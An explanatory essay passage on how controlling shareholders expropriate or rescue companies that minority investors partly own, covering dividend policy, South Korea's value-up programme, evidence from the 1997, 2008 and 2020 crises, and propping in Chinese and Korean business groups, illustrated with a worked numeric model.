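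These results support the idea that investors can extract dividends from a controller they distrust, if they notice the risk of expropriation. They don't show that investors in tightly controlled groups end up better off, because a controller who pays an extra 10 in dividends to calm investors may still be taking 20 from them in other ways.

### How much a dividend commits the controller

A company can cut its dividend next year, but Bajaj and colleagues cite John Lintner's 1956 finding that managers in the United States are reluctant to do so. If investors treat a cut as bad news, each increase partly commits the company to keep paying. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms in Developing Countries Use Dividend Policy to Build Trust* (2021) reports that this commitment is weaker in countries with weak institutions, where companies change their dividends more often and are more likely to cut them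 when profits fall.

A company in such a country can instead promise a percentage of its profits. Ellahie and Kaplan (2021), in *Show Me the Money! Dividend Policy in Countries with Weak Institutions*, found that companies there were more likely to announce such a policy, started paying dividends earlier in their lives, and moved faster towards their target payout ratio. If the cement company aims to pay out 40% of its profits and they rise from 100 to 200, adjusting at once would raise its dividend from 40 to 80. If it adjusts slowly, it might pay only 50 and leave the other 30 where the family can divert it.

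According to the blog, companies in weak-institution countries that adjusted their dividends quickly sold more new shares, and at a smaller discount to the market price. This revives part of the substitute model, in which controllers use dividends to build a reputation. Companies under weak law pay lower dividends on average, but some seem to win trust by letting investors share promptly in good years. However, the companies that adjusted quickly also had closer monitoring and better public information, so investors may have trusted them for those reasons.

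Promising a percentage of profits also leaves a loophole, because the controller can take money before the company counts its profits. Suppose the cement company would earn 100, but the family's trading firm buys its cement so cheaply that it earns only 50. It pays out 40% of this, or 20, as promised. The minority investors receive 14 instead of 28, and the family has moved 50 to its own firm. Regular dividends may also help the family sell more shares before anyone discovers the scheme.

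Cash that a company does not pay out can also go to the rest of the group. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *State Controlling Shareholders and Payout Policy*, studied listed Chinese companies under state control. When these companies reduced their dividends, they lent more to other companies in their groups, bought more from them, and lost market value. The managers of the parent companies seem to have kept the cash in the group to advance their careers, so even a controller who cannot legally pocket the money may prefer to keep it there.

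*Dividend Policy with Controlling Shareholders*, a 2015 law journal review, describes as overwhelming the evidence that companies with controllers pay out less, and argues that controllers use dividend policy to expropriate minority investors. But keeping cash in a company is not the same as taking it, since the company may have a good investment to make, such as a kiln.

### South Korea's value-up programme

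South Korea has recently tried to persuade controllers to pay out more. Families or founders control about 93% of its listed companies, according to one speaker at a 2026 forum. Korean shares have long traded at lower prices relative to profits than shares elsewhere, partly because investors worry about how companies treat them. In early 2024 the government launched the Corporate Value-Up Program to get listed companies to publish voluntary plans, according to AMRO (2026), a regional body that monitors Asian economies. Companies choose their own targets, such as for dividends or share buybacks, and the government promised tax incentives in return.

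Korea JoongAng Daily's *Share buybacks, retirements more than double since value-up initiative* (2026) gives the stock exchange's totals.

| Trillion won | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash dividends | 43.1 | 50.9 | +18% |
| Share buybacks | 8.2 | 20.1 | +145% |
| Cancelled shares | 4.8 | 21.4 | +346% |

A buyback also takes cash out of the controller's reach, although only shareholders who sell receive it. If the company keeps the shares, it can later sell them to someone who will vote with the controller. Cancelling them removes this option. Edaily reports that Korean law has required companies since March 2026 to cancel shares within a year of buying them back.

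Larger dividends do not necessarily mean that companies are sharing more of their profits. Dividends from companies on KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, reached a record for 2025, but Kwon (2026) reports in *Cash Dividends from KOSPI-Listed Companies Totaled 52.8 Trillion Won Last Year* that the payout ratio fell slightly because semiconductor profits had grown even faster. ISS puts the median payout ratio for 2024 at only 21.3%, after a sharp recovery, and notes that shareholder returns still lagged those in major markets.

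The voluntary plans came mainly from large companies. Digital Today reports that 174 companies had published one by the end of 2025. They made up only 5% to 6% of listed companies but more than half of total market value. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Listed firms in Korea increase dividend payouts by over 15 percent* (2026) reports that, of 694 companies surveyed, 53.5% raised their dividends in 2025 and 21.9% cut them, while the main share index rose by 75.7% that year.

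Some of the largest changes came from four banking groups, KB, Shinhan, Hana and Woori. According to The Korea Times' *AI rout puts Korea's corporate value-up drive back in spotlight* (2026), they raised their payout ratios from about 25% to nearly 50% in two years, and investors now value their shares much more highly. None of the four has a controlling family, however, so their example shows that investors reward higher payouts but not that controlling families will pay them.

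Samsung Electronics, which has a controlling family, plans to return 90 to 110 trillion won to shareholders for 2026. The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix payouts test South Korea’s reform drive* (2026) reports that some investors were disappointed because Samsung had not committed to buybacks and might rely on special dividends, which they thought would suit the family more than minority shareholders. A special dividend pays every share the same amount, but it does not commit the company to paying again the next year. One fund manager attributed much of the payout to an exceptional market for memory chips rather than a new attitude towards shareholders. Korean shares were still trading at 4.3 times expected 2027 profits, compared with 11 times for the Asia-Pacific region.

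Investors seem to want a predictable dividend policy. A Morgan Stanley strategist at the forum said that consistency mattered more than the size of payouts, much as Ellahie and Kaplan's results suggest. The government has also been strengthening shareholders' rights, for instance through cumulative voting, which lets minority investors put all their votes behind one board candidate. If payout ratios rise over the next few years, this legal pressure may deserve as much credit as the voluntary plans, as the outcome model implies. *Korea tightens corporate governance disclosure rules to strengthen shareholder protections* (Park, 2026) describes new rules that, from November 2026, require companies to announce their year-end dividends at least six weeks before the annual meeting. Shareholders will have longer to object to a low dividend, but the rules don't require companies to pay a dividend.

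## Did expropriation rise when the future lost its value in the Asian crisis of 1997-98?

Most of the restraints described so far depend on the company having a future. A controller leaves money in the company because the company can invest it well, or because investors will reward good conduct later. If that future loses its value, we would expect the controller to take more. The Asian financial crisis let economists test this, because it hit hundreds of companies whose owners they could trace.

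On 2 July 1997 Thailand stopped defending the exchange rate of its currency, the baht. Investors then pulled money out of Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and South Korea as well. As the currencies fell, companies that had borrowed in dollars owed far more in local money, and many banks stopped lending. The International Monetary Fund organised large emergency loans for Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea. By mid-1998 the Indonesian rupiah had lost more than 80% of its dollar value, and Indonesia's output fell by about 13% that year. South Korea recovered fastest and was growing strongly again in 1999.

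### Two reasons to take more

In the one-period model, the controller takes S = k(1 − αR), where R is the return on money left in the company. Suppose again that the cement company has 100 to invest, the family's stake α is 30% and k is 60. With R at 1.3, the family takes 36.6. In a crisis, hardly anyone builds and the company sells its cement at a loss. If R falls to 0.9, each unit left in the company brings the family 0.27 instead of 0.39, so the family takes 43.8.

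This hurts the minority investors because the company has less money left to invest and earns less on it. The table shows how the value of their 70% stake changes under different levels of investor protection, first when R falls from 1.3 to 0.9 and then when it returns to 1.3.

| | Taken in normal times | Taken in the crisis | Fall in minority investors' value | Later rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
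| Taking is impossible | 0 | 0 | 31% | 44% |
| Strong protection (k = 20) | 12.2 | 14.6 | 33% | 49% |
| Weak protection (k = 60) | 36.6 | 43.8 | 39% | 63% |
| Very weak protection (k = 80) | 48.8 | 58.4 | 44% | 78% |

The minority investors lose 31% even if the controlling owner takes nothing, because the company's investments have gone bad. Where investor protection is weak, extra taking adds only about 8 percentage points. The model can therefore help explain why some countries and companies fell further than others, but most of the fall in the model comes from the crisis itself.

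A crisis can also give a family reason to take more by making access to outside capital less valuable, even if the company's return on the money it already has doesn't change. In the simple choice between taking 30 and keeping access to capital worth 5 a year, a family with a discount factor of 0.9 values that access at 45, so it doesn't take the 30. Suppose that in a crisis nobody will buy new shares from any company, honest or not. If the family expects this to last three years, its access is worth 32.8 today and it still doesn't take the 30. If it expects four years, its access is worth 29.5 and it takes the 30.

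The fear of bankruptcy has a similar effect. A 10% chance each year of losing the company lowers the family's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81. Its access to capital is then worth 21.3, so the family takes the 30 even if investors are still buying shares.

A fall in R gives even a family that will never sell another share more reason to expropriate, while a closed capital market does so only for a family that had hoped to raise money there. A crisis can also discourage expropriation if a family runs short of cash and must sell shares that year to keep operating, because investors' opinion of it then matters more than before.

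Access to capital may not have restrained the largest companies much. DFAT, Australia's foreign affairs and trade department, reported that until 1997 many companies in East Asia, above all the biggest, faced little competition when they raised money. In South Korea, the biggest business groups could borrow despite a bad reputation. *The Korean Economic Crisis and Corporate Governance System* (Joh 2004) found that banks kept lending to groups whose losses had wiped out their shareholders' capital, and that the government had repeatedly rescued large firms since the 1970s. If a family could borrow however it behaved, losing access to capital in the crisis would have removed little restraint. If such families expropriated more in 1997, falling returns are a likelier reason than lost access to capital.

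### Countries and companies that fell furthest

Johnson and colleagues compared 25 emerging markets to see why some currencies and stock markets fell further than others in 1997-98. Measures of corporate governance, particularly of how effectively the law protected minority shareholders, explained the differences better than the usual macroeconomic measures did. Expropriation could affect a currency as well as share prices, because foreigners who expect controllers to take more will sell their shares and move the money home.

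The comparison covers only 25 countries, and those with weak investor protection tend to differ from the rest in other ways, such as the quality of their banks and the honesty of their officials. Johnson and colleagues found that prices fell further where protection was weak, but they did not observe whether expropriation had increased and offered it only as "a possible explanation".

Comparing companies within the same country removes some of these differences. Mitton (2002), in *A Cross-Firm Analysis of the Impact of Corporate Governance*, studied 398 companies in Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. Share prices held up significantly better at companies with signs of fuller disclosure, either an audit by one of the six largest international accounting firms or American depositary receipts (ADRs), certificates that allow a foreign company's shares to trade in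 the United States. They also held up better at companies with large outside shareholders and at companies with a single line of business.

Mitton concluded that individual companies have some power to prevent expropriation where the law does not, but each result has another possible explanation. A company with ADRs could still raise dollars in New York when its home market had closed. That might have deterred its controller from expropriating by keeping the company's reputation valuable, or it might only have helped the company pay its bills. Companies that attract American investors may also export more, and exporters gain when their own currency falls.

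The result for large outside shareholders is a little surprising, because Faccio and colleagues concluded from dividend data that such shareholders made expropriation worse in Asia. Perhaps they help the controller in good years but defend their own money in a crisis. The two studies also used different companies and measures, so they may not conflict.

*Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, And Firm Value*, an early version of an article that Michael Lemmon and Karl Lins published in 2003, came closer to testing the effect of the controller's incentives. It covered more than 800 companies in eight East Asian countries. Minority investors were most exposed at companies where pyramids or cross-shareholdings gave insiders a larger share of the votes than of the profits. During the crisis, Tobin's q fell 12% more at these companies than at others, and their shares underperformed by about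 9% a year, after adjusting for country, industry and measures of risk. In the published article, shares of companies whose managers had many votes but a smaller claim on the profits returned 10 to 20 percentage points less than those of other companies.

Lemmon and Lins found no such difference in performance between the two kinds of company before the crisis. If companies in pyramids had simply been badly run, they should have lagged in good years too.

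A 9% gap is large enough to imply substantial extra expropriation. Suppose a share pays 10 a year and is worth 90 when investors expect the family to take nothing. If they instead expect the family to take half of the payments for the next two years and then stop, the share loses 8.6, or 9.5% of its value. For the gap to reach 19%, investors would have to expect the family to take everything for two years.

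The one-period formula does not straightforwardly predict what Lemmon and Lins found, because in the formula companies whose controllers have small stakes fall less in a crisis, not more. A family with a 10% stake already takes 52.2 in normal times and raises this only to 54.6 when R falls to 0.9, so the minority investors' shares lose 34%. A family with a 60% stake takes only 13.2 in normal times, because it has so much to gain from the company's investments. When R falls to 0.9, it takes 27.6, and the minority investors' shares lose 42%.

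Companies in pyramids would fall further only if the controller's extra votes raised k, which is the entrenchment effect. The crisis results therefore support the explanation that extra votes and low returns together increase expropriation, but they provide little evidence on whether a larger cash-flow stake protects investors in bad times.

A 2004 study of South Korea by Jae-Seung Baek, Jun-Koo Kang and Kyung Suh Park fits this reading. It examined the share prices of more than 600 Korean companies during the crisis. Prices fell less at companies with more foreign shareholders, better disclosure or other sources of outside finance. They fell more at companies where the controller's share of the votes exceeded its share of the profits, and at those that borrowed more from their main bank. Companies in the family-run business groups known as chaebol also fell further when the controlling family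 owned a concentrated stake. Other features of the chaebol, above all their debts, may explain this, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large family stake reliably protects minority investors in a crisis.

These studies inferred expropriation from the pattern of falls in share prices and did not observe it directly. Share prices can fall because investors fear theft that never takes place, or for unrelated reasons that happen to affect the same companies. Better evidence would come from records of what each company sold to its controller's private firms before and during the crisis, and at what price. Few Asian companies published such records in 1997, and controllers who were cheating had good reason to leave them incomplete.

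### Did the weakest companies also recover most?

If low returns make controllers take more, they should take less when returns recover. In the table above, the minority investors' shares fall by 39% under weak protection and 33% under strong protection, and then rise by 63% and 49%. The shares that fall most should therefore also rebound most.

*Do controlling shareholders' expropriation incentives imply a link between corporate governance and firm value?* (Bae, Baek and colleagues, 2012) presents a model of this kind and tests both halves of the prediction. Asian companies with weaker corporate governance lost more of their share value than others during the 1997 crisis and gained more during the recovery. The paper also reports a similar pattern among Latin American companies around Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, which makes it less likely that the Asian result reflects something peculiar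 to the region.

The rebound helps to answer an objection to the earlier studies. Investors may have paid little attention to governance while Asia was booming, and the crisis may have alerted them to dangers that had been there all along. If so, the shares of weakly governed companies would have fallen and stayed low, because the dangers remained. The rebound suggests that investors thought the danger itself had grown and then shrunk. Investors might also have forgotten the lesson once prices began to rise, but they would have had to forget it very quickly.

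The recovery also counts against the idea that weakly governed companies were simply worse businesses that the crisis exposed. If their factories had turned out to be worthless in 1998, they would not have been among the strongest performers when the economy recovered.

A larger rebound can have causes other than expropriation, though. Any share that falls further than others and then returns to its old price must rise by a larger percentage. A share that falls from 100 to 50 gains 100% when it recovers, while one that falls from 100 to 80 gains 25%. Anything that makes a company more sensitive to both downturns and recoveries will therefore produce the pattern that Bae and colleagues found.

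Reform could also have produced the rebound. South Korea and other countries tightened their company law and bank supervision after the crisis, and companies strengthened their boards and audits. The worst-governed companies had the most room to improve. In the formula, if R stays at 0.9 but reform reduces k from 60 to 20, the family takes 14.6 instead of 43.8. The minority investors' shares then gain 52% even though returns have not improved, which is more than the 49% that well-protected shares gain when returns recover fully. Such a rebound would still mean that expropriation had held prices down, but reform would have reduced it, rather than higher returns.

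### Debt and risk

Debt is the most obvious rival explanation, because it makes shares rise and fall more sharply. Joh gives the average debt of Korean companies in 1997 as 396% of shareholders' equity (assets minus debts), compared with 154% in the United States, 193% in Japan and 86% in Taiwan (for 1996). If those ratios reflected true values, a 10% fall in a company's assets would wipe out about half of the shareholders' equity in South Korea, a quarter in the United States and less than a fifth in Taiwan. If the assets then recovered, the Korean equity would double, so shares could fall and rebound sharply even if controlling owners took nothing.

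The largest groups had even more debt. Among the thirty largest chaebol, the average debt-to-equity ratio rose from 348% in 1995 to 519% in 1997, and 18 of them made losses that year. The companies within a group guaranteed one another's loans, so a weak company could borrow on a strong one's credit. These guarantees fell from 4.7 times the groups' equity in 1993 to less than their equity by 1997. When one company failed, it could bring down others that had guaranteed its debts.

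Six of the thirty defaulted during 1997, with combined debts of 24 trillion won, equal to 5.3% of national product. Joh argues that they failed before the other Asian economies collapsed, because their profits were too low to cover their loan payments, and that foreign lenders who later withdrew made the crisis worse but did not cause it. Her dates only partly support this. Hanbo, Sammi and Jinro defaulted between January and April, before Thailand let the baht fall. Kia, the largest of the six, defaulted afterwards, on 15 July, and Haitai and New-Core defaulted in November. All six failed before South Korea asked the International Monetary Fund for help later that month.

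Debt and expropriation partly overlap as explanations, because a controller who wants to keep its votes has a reason to borrow instead of selling shares. Earlier research found that Asian companies had more debt when the gap between the controller's share of votes and its share of profits was wider. If a family borrows heavily to build a group it can exploit, and the debt then lowers the share price, a study that adjusts for debt will understate the harm done by the family's control. Without that adjustment, the study will attribute to the family's control losses that any heavily indebted company would have suffered.

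Joh studied profits instead of share prices to get closer to what controllers were doing. She used 4,702 yearly observations of listed Korean companies from 1993 to 1997, excluding financial and state-controlled firms, and adjusted for debt, size, industry, exports and other characteristics. Profits were lower relative to sales where the controlling family's votes through other companies exceeded its own shareholding by more. Her estimates imply that a gap 10 percentage points wider was associated with a profit margin about 0.2 points lower, while family ownership 10 points higher was associated with a margin about 0.5 points higher. Companies in one of the seventy largest chaebol had margins 1.3 to 1.6 points lower.

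Joh concluded that controlling shareholders had diverted resources from their companies before the crisis began. But low profits could also come from poor management, or from a founder's wish to own one of the country's biggest groups, which is a private benefit but not tunneling. The gap between control and ownership has a statistically clear but small effect on profits. Since four of her five years came before 1997, her results are about the level of expropriation in ordinary times and don't show whether it rose in the crisis.

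They also make South Korea an awkward place to test the theory of falling returns. According to Joh, capital there had earned less than its opportunity cost (what the money could have earned elsewhere) for almost ten years before the crisis. If R was already low, the formula implies that controllers were taking nearly as much before 1997 as during the crisis. With R at 1.0, the cement family takes 42, and a fall to 0.9 raises that by less than 2. A study that finds much worse performance at weakly governed Korean companies in the crisis therefore probably reflects something besides extra taking, such as debt or the end of easy bank credit.

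Lemmon and Lins adjusted for differences in risk, and their results for companies in pyramids held. But such adjustments are based on how sharply a company's shares moved in the past, in this case during a boom. A company with large dollar debts would have looked quite safe while the baht and the rupiah held steady against the dollar.

### Lost political favours in Malaysia

Some companies may have fallen in value because they lost benefits from the government. In *Cronyism and Capital Controls* (2003), Simon Johnson and Todd Mitton identified Malaysian companies whose owners or managers had close ties to leading politicians and estimated how much of the change in the companies' value came from those ties.

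Politically connected Malaysian companies lost about $60 billion in market value between July 1997 and August 1998. Johnson and Mitton attributed roughly 9% of this, or a little over $5 billion, to the falling value of the companies' connections, since a government short of money has fewer favours to give. In September 1998 the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, dismissed his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim, and restricted the movement of money out of the country. Companies with strong ties to Mahathir gained about $5 billion that month, and Johnson and Mitton attributed about 32% of the gain to those ties.

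Lost favours explain only 9% of the fall. But the Malaysian companies show a fall and rebound that had nothing to do with controllers taking more and then less from shareholders. A subsidy or a cheap state loan may even benefit minority investors, because it brings money into the company at the taxpayer's expense. If companies with political friends also tend to have weak governance, some of the effect of politics will look like expropriation in a study that compares companies with weak and strong governance. The friends of a prime minister may also find it easier to cheat their shareholders, so the two effects would be hard to separate even with good data on both.

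### The crises of 2008 and 2020

Later crises allow the same idea to be tested on many more companies, including those in rich countries. Karl Lins, Paolo Volpin and Hannes Wagner (2013) studied more than 8,500 companies in 35 countries during the global financial crisis of 2008-09. Family-controlled companies did significantly worse on the stock market than others. They also cut investment more, and those that cut it more did worse still. Within family business groups, a cash shortage in one part reduced investment elsewhere.

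Lins and his colleagues concluded that the families were trying to preserve their companies, and the benefits of controlling them, at the outside shareholders' expense. This differs from tunneling, because a family that cancels a profitable kiln to save cash moves nothing to a private firm. But it does fit a broader version of the prediction. The family decides what the company does in a crisis, and with its fortune and name in one company, it would not accept the risk of bankruptcy that a diversified investor would accept for a good project.

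Good governance did not always help in 2008. David Erkens, Mingyi Hung and Pedro Matos found that, among 296 financial firms in 30 countries, those with more independent boards and more institutional ownership had worse returns. Firms with more institutional ownership had taken more risk beforehand, apparently because their shareholders wanted it. Those with more independent boards had raised more new capital during the crisis, which protected lenders at shareholders' expense. Minority investors in a bank can lose money because managers serve shareholders too eagerly, a risk that governance measures designed to detect theft will not capture.

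In the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, the result for families was the opposite. Wenzhi Ding, Ross Levine and colleagues compared the share prices of more than 6,700 companies in 61 economies as cases rose in 2020. Prices fell less at companies with more cash, less debt, higher profits and less entrenched executives. They also fell less at family-controlled companies, especially when the family held its shares directly and employed outside managers.

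A family that holds its shares directly has no pyramid and usually no large gap between its share of the votes and its share of the profits, so this last detail is consistent with the evidence from 1997. The pandemic was also a much shorter shock. Central banks intervened within weeks, and stock markets in many countries had recovered most of their losses by the end of the year. Companies with sound businesses could expect to invest and raise money again soon, and in the choice above, a one-year closure would not persuade the family to take the 30.

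Family control was therefore associated with worse returns in 2008 and better returns in 2020, and it is a poor proxy for expropriation. Most families in these samples probably did not expropriate minority investors in either crisis, and some may have used their own money to keep their companies running.

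## When do controllers put their own money in instead of taking money out?

During and after the Asian crisis, some controlling families used private wealth to save companies that other people partly owned. Friedman and colleagues collected three cases from press reports. When Samsung Motors, a subsidiary of South Korea's Samsung group, was close to bankruptcy in the summer of 1999, Lee Kun Hee, the head of the group's controlling family, gave up some of his personal wealth to pay its debts. In Thailand, the controlling shareholders of the conglomerate CP Group sold stakes in a Shanghai motorcycle maker, a brewery and several retail chains, apparently to put cash into the group's listed Thai companies. Indonesia's Salim group sold private assets in the Netherlands to bail out listed companies in Indonesia and the Philippines.

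A controller can also prop up one company with other people's money, by tunneling from another company. Salim's listed company in Hong Kong, First Pacific, agreed to buy 40% of the Indonesian food company Indofood for $650 million. Some of First Pacific's minority shareholders worried that the deal expropriated them to prop up Indofood.

Nobody knows how common such rescues are. Families can usually hide them, and minority investors have no reason to complain when money comes in.

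### Why a controller might pay the company's debts

Friedman and colleagues repeat the one-period model every year and add debt. Each year, the controller, who still has a stake α, takes S from the company's funds I and lets the company invest the rest at a return R. The company also owes its lenders a fixed payment D each year. If it cannot pay, it closes, and the controller loses everything it expected to get from the company later. The controller knows R before deciding how much to take, but outside investors never learn it.

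In this model lenders can't seize anything when a company defaults, so the controller pays the debt only to keep the company in business. Friedman and colleagues thought the assumption about lenders was close to the truth in several countries. In Thailand, for example, a bankruptcy typically took up to ten years, and creditors seem to have recovered very little.

The company can pay its lenders only if R(I − S) is at least D, so the controller can take at most I − D/R. If that amount is negative, the controller has to put money in to keep the company going. A controller that gives up on the company instead takes k, the most that is worth taking, and keeps k/2 after costs. Friedman and colleagues call this looting, as opposed to the routine stealing that a company can survive.

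Suppose again that the cement company has 100 to invest, the family's stake is 30% and k is 60. The company owes lenders 80 a year. The family values the company's future at 100 today, a little under four times what it gets from the company in a normal year.

| Return R | Taken if the company had no debt | Most the family can take if the lenders are to be paid | What the family does |
|---|---|---|---|
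| 1.3 | 36.6 | 38.5 | Takes 36.6 |
| 0.9 | 43.8 | 11.1 | Takes 11.1 |
| 0.7 | 47.4 | −14.3 | Puts in 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 51.0 | −60.0 | Takes 60 and lets the company close |

When the return R is 0.7, the rescue costs the family 16, because moving money in either direction costs S²/2k in the model. The family keeps a future worth 100, for a net gain of 84, compared with 30 from looting. When R is 0.5, a rescue costs 90 and leaves only 10, so the family loots. The family switches from looting to rescue once R exceeds about 0.53.

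Debt therefore commits the family to rescuing the company in a moderately bad year. Without the debt, the company could survive a return of 0.7 while the family took 47.4 from it. Lenders who understand this may lend even where no court will help them, and Friedman and colleagues suggest this is one reason companies in countries with weak law rely so much on borrowing.

The same debt makes looting more likely in a very bad year. If the company owed 60 instead of 80 and its future were still worth 100, the family would loot only at returns below about 0.40. At a return of 0.5, it would put in 20 and save the company. With no debt, the company would never go bankrupt and the family would never loot it, although it would still steal every year. Friedman and colleagues think this may help explain why some countries with weak institutions grow fast and also suffer severe crises. They cite Russia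 after the devaluation of August 1998, when most failures of banks and companies involved complete looting, and creditors and minority investors got nothing.

Whether the family rescues the company depends on how much it values the company's future. At a return of 0.7, it pays for the rescue only if that future is worth at least 46. If it expected no future, it would loot the company even in a normal year, because looting would bring it 30 and staying honest with the lenders would bring it 26.2. Friedman and colleagues also allow for the tendency of bad years to follow bad years, which makes the future lose value just when a rescue becomes expensive. A family might therefore save its company in a short recession but loot it in one that it expects to last.

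### What the family is saving

In a normal year, the family's lawful share of the cement company's profits is only 0.7, because most of what the company earns goes to lenders. The family gets another 25.4 from stealing, after costs. So when it puts its own money in to protect its future income from the company, almost all of that income is from stealing. The company's heavy debt raises this proportion, but without debt the family would still get about half of its income from the company by stealing.

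A rescue therefore shows investors that the family values the company's future, but it doesn't prove goodwill. An honest family might save the company out of pride or because it expects good profits, while a dishonest one might save it to keep taking money from it for another ten years.

Minority investors don't gain much at first, either. In the year when the family puts in 14.3, the company earns 80 and pays all of it to the lenders. Shareholders receive nothing that year, but the company survives.

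Riyanto and Toolsema, in *Tunneling and propping* (2008), argue that tunneling alone cannot explain why pyramids exist unless outside investors are shortsighted, because investors who foresee it will pay less for the shares. If the controlling family also props up its companies, investors may accept some expropriation in return for implicit insurance against bankruptcy. Suppose a share is worth 100 if the company survives and nothing if it fails. If an independent company has a 20% chance of failing, its shares are worth 80. Shares in a company whose family takes 15 but always prevents failure are worth 85. If Friedman and colleagues are right, however, families stop providing this insurance in the worst years.

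### Debt and share prices in the crisis

Friedman and colleagues could not observe rescues directly, so they looked for indirect signs, such as heavier debt at badly governed companies. They compared the debts of companies in emerging markets with CLSA's governance ratings, leaving out the part of the rating that gave credit for low debt. Among 356 non-financial companies, those rated 10 points higher had debt-to-assets ratios about 2.3 percentage points lower on average. With financial companies included, the difference shrank to about 1.5 points and the evidence for it was weaker.

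Asian companies accounted for most of this result. In a larger sample, Asian companies with one of the six biggest international auditors had debt ratios 3.4 points lower than others, but in Western Europe the choice of auditor made no significant difference. Friedman and colleagues were not confident that poor governance caused the higher debt. Badly governed companies may borrow because nobody will buy their shares at a decent price.

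Their other test used share prices between July 1997 and August 1998 in the five economies that the crisis hit hardest. Shares in companies with more debt fell further. But if families rescue indebted companies, debt should do less harm where rescues are easy. Friedman and colleagues assumed that a controller who can easily tunnel can also easily prop, so they looked at companies in pyramids.

Among 184 companies outside pyramids, a debt ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with a share return 4.4 points lower. Among 121 companies in pyramids, the return was only 1.9 points lower. The difference was barely statistically significant. Pyramid companies with little debt did worse than similar companies outside pyramids, so being in a pyramid did not in itself protect a company.

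The assumption about tunneling and propping is plausible as far as ability goes. A family that can make the cement company sell land cheaply to its private firm can also make the private firm overpay for the land. But the family may not be willing to do so. With its 30% stake, it gained 28 by moving 40 out of the company. If it moves 40 in, it gets back only 12 through its stake, a loss of 28. The smaller the stake, the more the family gains by tunneling and the more it loses by propping, so a pyramid could just as well bring more theft in a crisis and no rescues.

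Debt might also have hurt companies in pyramids less for reasons unrelated to the family's own money. In South Korea, investors may have expected the banks to keep lending, or other companies in the group to cover the loans they had guaranteed.

### Bidding to save a company in China

Chinese regulators unintentionally created a better test in 1998, when the stock exchanges began giving a "special treatment" label to listed companies in trouble, most often after two years of losses. Companies that did not recover within two years faced delisting. *Bad News is Good News* (Bai, Liu and Song, 2004) reports that the 66 companies labeled by 2000 beat the market by an average of 31.8 percentage points from three months before the label to two years after it.

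Bai and colleagues attribute this to a fight for control. The central government rationed stock market listings, so local officials did not want to lose one. If the controller, usually a state-owned enterprise, had no convincing rescue plan, they would support a rival who did. Of the 66 companies, 35 got a new controller within two years, compared with fewer than 10% of other listed companies. Beijing CCID, for example, gave its main asset, a computer newspaper, to a struggling company called Hong Kong and Macau Industrial in exchange for 90 million shares. The newspaper added 67 million yuan to the company's 2000 results, which showed a profit of 28 million, and the company lost the label in March 2001.

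The amount that rivals put in shows what control is worth to them. If the winner puts in 31.8% of the company's value and owns 39% of the shares, the average for these companies, it gets back 39% of the money through its shares and gives 19.4% of the company's value to the other shareholders. It keeps the listing only if the rescue works, and 38 of the 66 companies (58%) shed the label in time. The winner would therefore break even if control were worth 19.4% divided by 38/66, or about 34% of the company's value. Bai and colleagues estimate 33.5%, more than twice the average that Dyck and Zingales found across 39 countries.

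This calculation assumes that the controllers' contributions caused the whole rise in the share price, rather than better management or closer supervision. As evidence for this, Bai and colleagues report that the rise was unrelated to companies' later profitability. The rise was larger where other big shareholders were better placed to mount a rival bid, and smaller where the company had more debt, which fits the idea that heavy debt can make a rescue too expensive to be worthwhile. They conclude that how much controllers put in depends on how much they can tunnel later.

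Controllers who put money into a company may also take it out again soon afterward. In *Propping through related party transactions*, Jian and Wong (2010) found that Chinese listed companies raised their reported earnings between 1998 and 2002 by selling unusually large amounts to their controlling owners. They often seem to have done this to raise outside capital, since companies had to reach a minimum profitability before they could sell new shares to their shareholders. After the extra sales, the companies lent significant amounts of cash back to the controlling owners.

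Some of the sales were also worth less than they seemed. Tianjin Nankai Guard made 92% of its 2002 sales to a subsidiary of its parent company. The following year the subsidiary could not pay its bills, sales to it almost stopped, and the company went from a profit of 70 million yuan to a small loss.

Peng, Wei and Yang, in *Tunneling or propping* (2011), tested the model with Chinese companies' deals with their controllers between 1998 and 2004. Share prices tended to fall when financially sound companies announced such deals and to rise when companies at risk of delisting did. Peng, Wei and Yang also found that controllers could use every type of deal in the sample to take money out or put it in, depending on the company's condition, and that both happened in the same company at different times. These findings are the closest match to what Friedman and colleagues predicted, although they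 show only how investors expected the deals to turn out.

Controllers seem to take money out more often than they put it in. *Tunneling and propping up*, another study of Chinese companies' deals with related parties, found more tunneling than propping on balance. Companies disclosed significantly less about the deals that took money out. The companies that controllers propped up were larger, had more state ownership and had performed worse the year before.

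### Which companies does a group save?

In a business group, the money for a rescue often comes from another company in the group. Bae, Cheon and Kang (2008), in *Intragroup Propping*, found that when one company in a Korean chaebol announced higher or lower earnings, the market value of the others moved in the same direction. Investors would react this way if they expected a prosperous company to help weaker ones in its group. But companies in a group may also share customers or a brand, so good news about one could be good news about the others without any rescue.

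Cheung, Haw and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in Hong Kong family groups. It was weaker when the announcing company had a larger or more independent board, and stronger when a member of the controlling family was its executive chair. Shared customers would not explain that difference as easily. It suggests that independent directors protect their own company's minority investors from having to pay for another company's rescue, which First Pacific's shareholders feared they would have to do.

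Business groups do not save all their companies. Ferris, Hanousek and colleagues (2022), in *The Unloved Stepchild*, followed about two million companies in 25 European countries from 2000 to 2018. Companies in business groups defaulted slightly less often than independent ones but were liquidated more often. Owners tended to save companies that mattered to the group, such as those that controlled other companies, and to let less important ones die. Few of these companies can have been listed, so this is evidence about which companies owners choose to save, not about how they treat minority shareholders. Still, it suggests that the implicit insurance is worth less to shareholders in a company at the bottom of a pyramid, where the family's own stake is usually smallest.

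Similarly, *Sectoral Impact of the COVID-19 Outbreak* (2023), a study of South Korea's chaebol, reports that other group companies subsidised affiliates in the industries that the pandemic hurt less. Affiliates in the worst-hit industries lost more value than their competitors in early 2020 and then rebounded more strongly, but over the whole period they did no better than similar companies outside the chaebol.

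In the model, controllers also give up on the companies in the deepest trouble, but the Korean subsidies may not have been rescues. *Crises as Opportunities for Growth* argues that in a crisis, a group's internal funds let its companies take market share from independent rivals that cannot raise money. A controller with that aim would support its strongest companies, whether or not they were in danger.

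## Why did Yukos turn from asset stripping to transparency?

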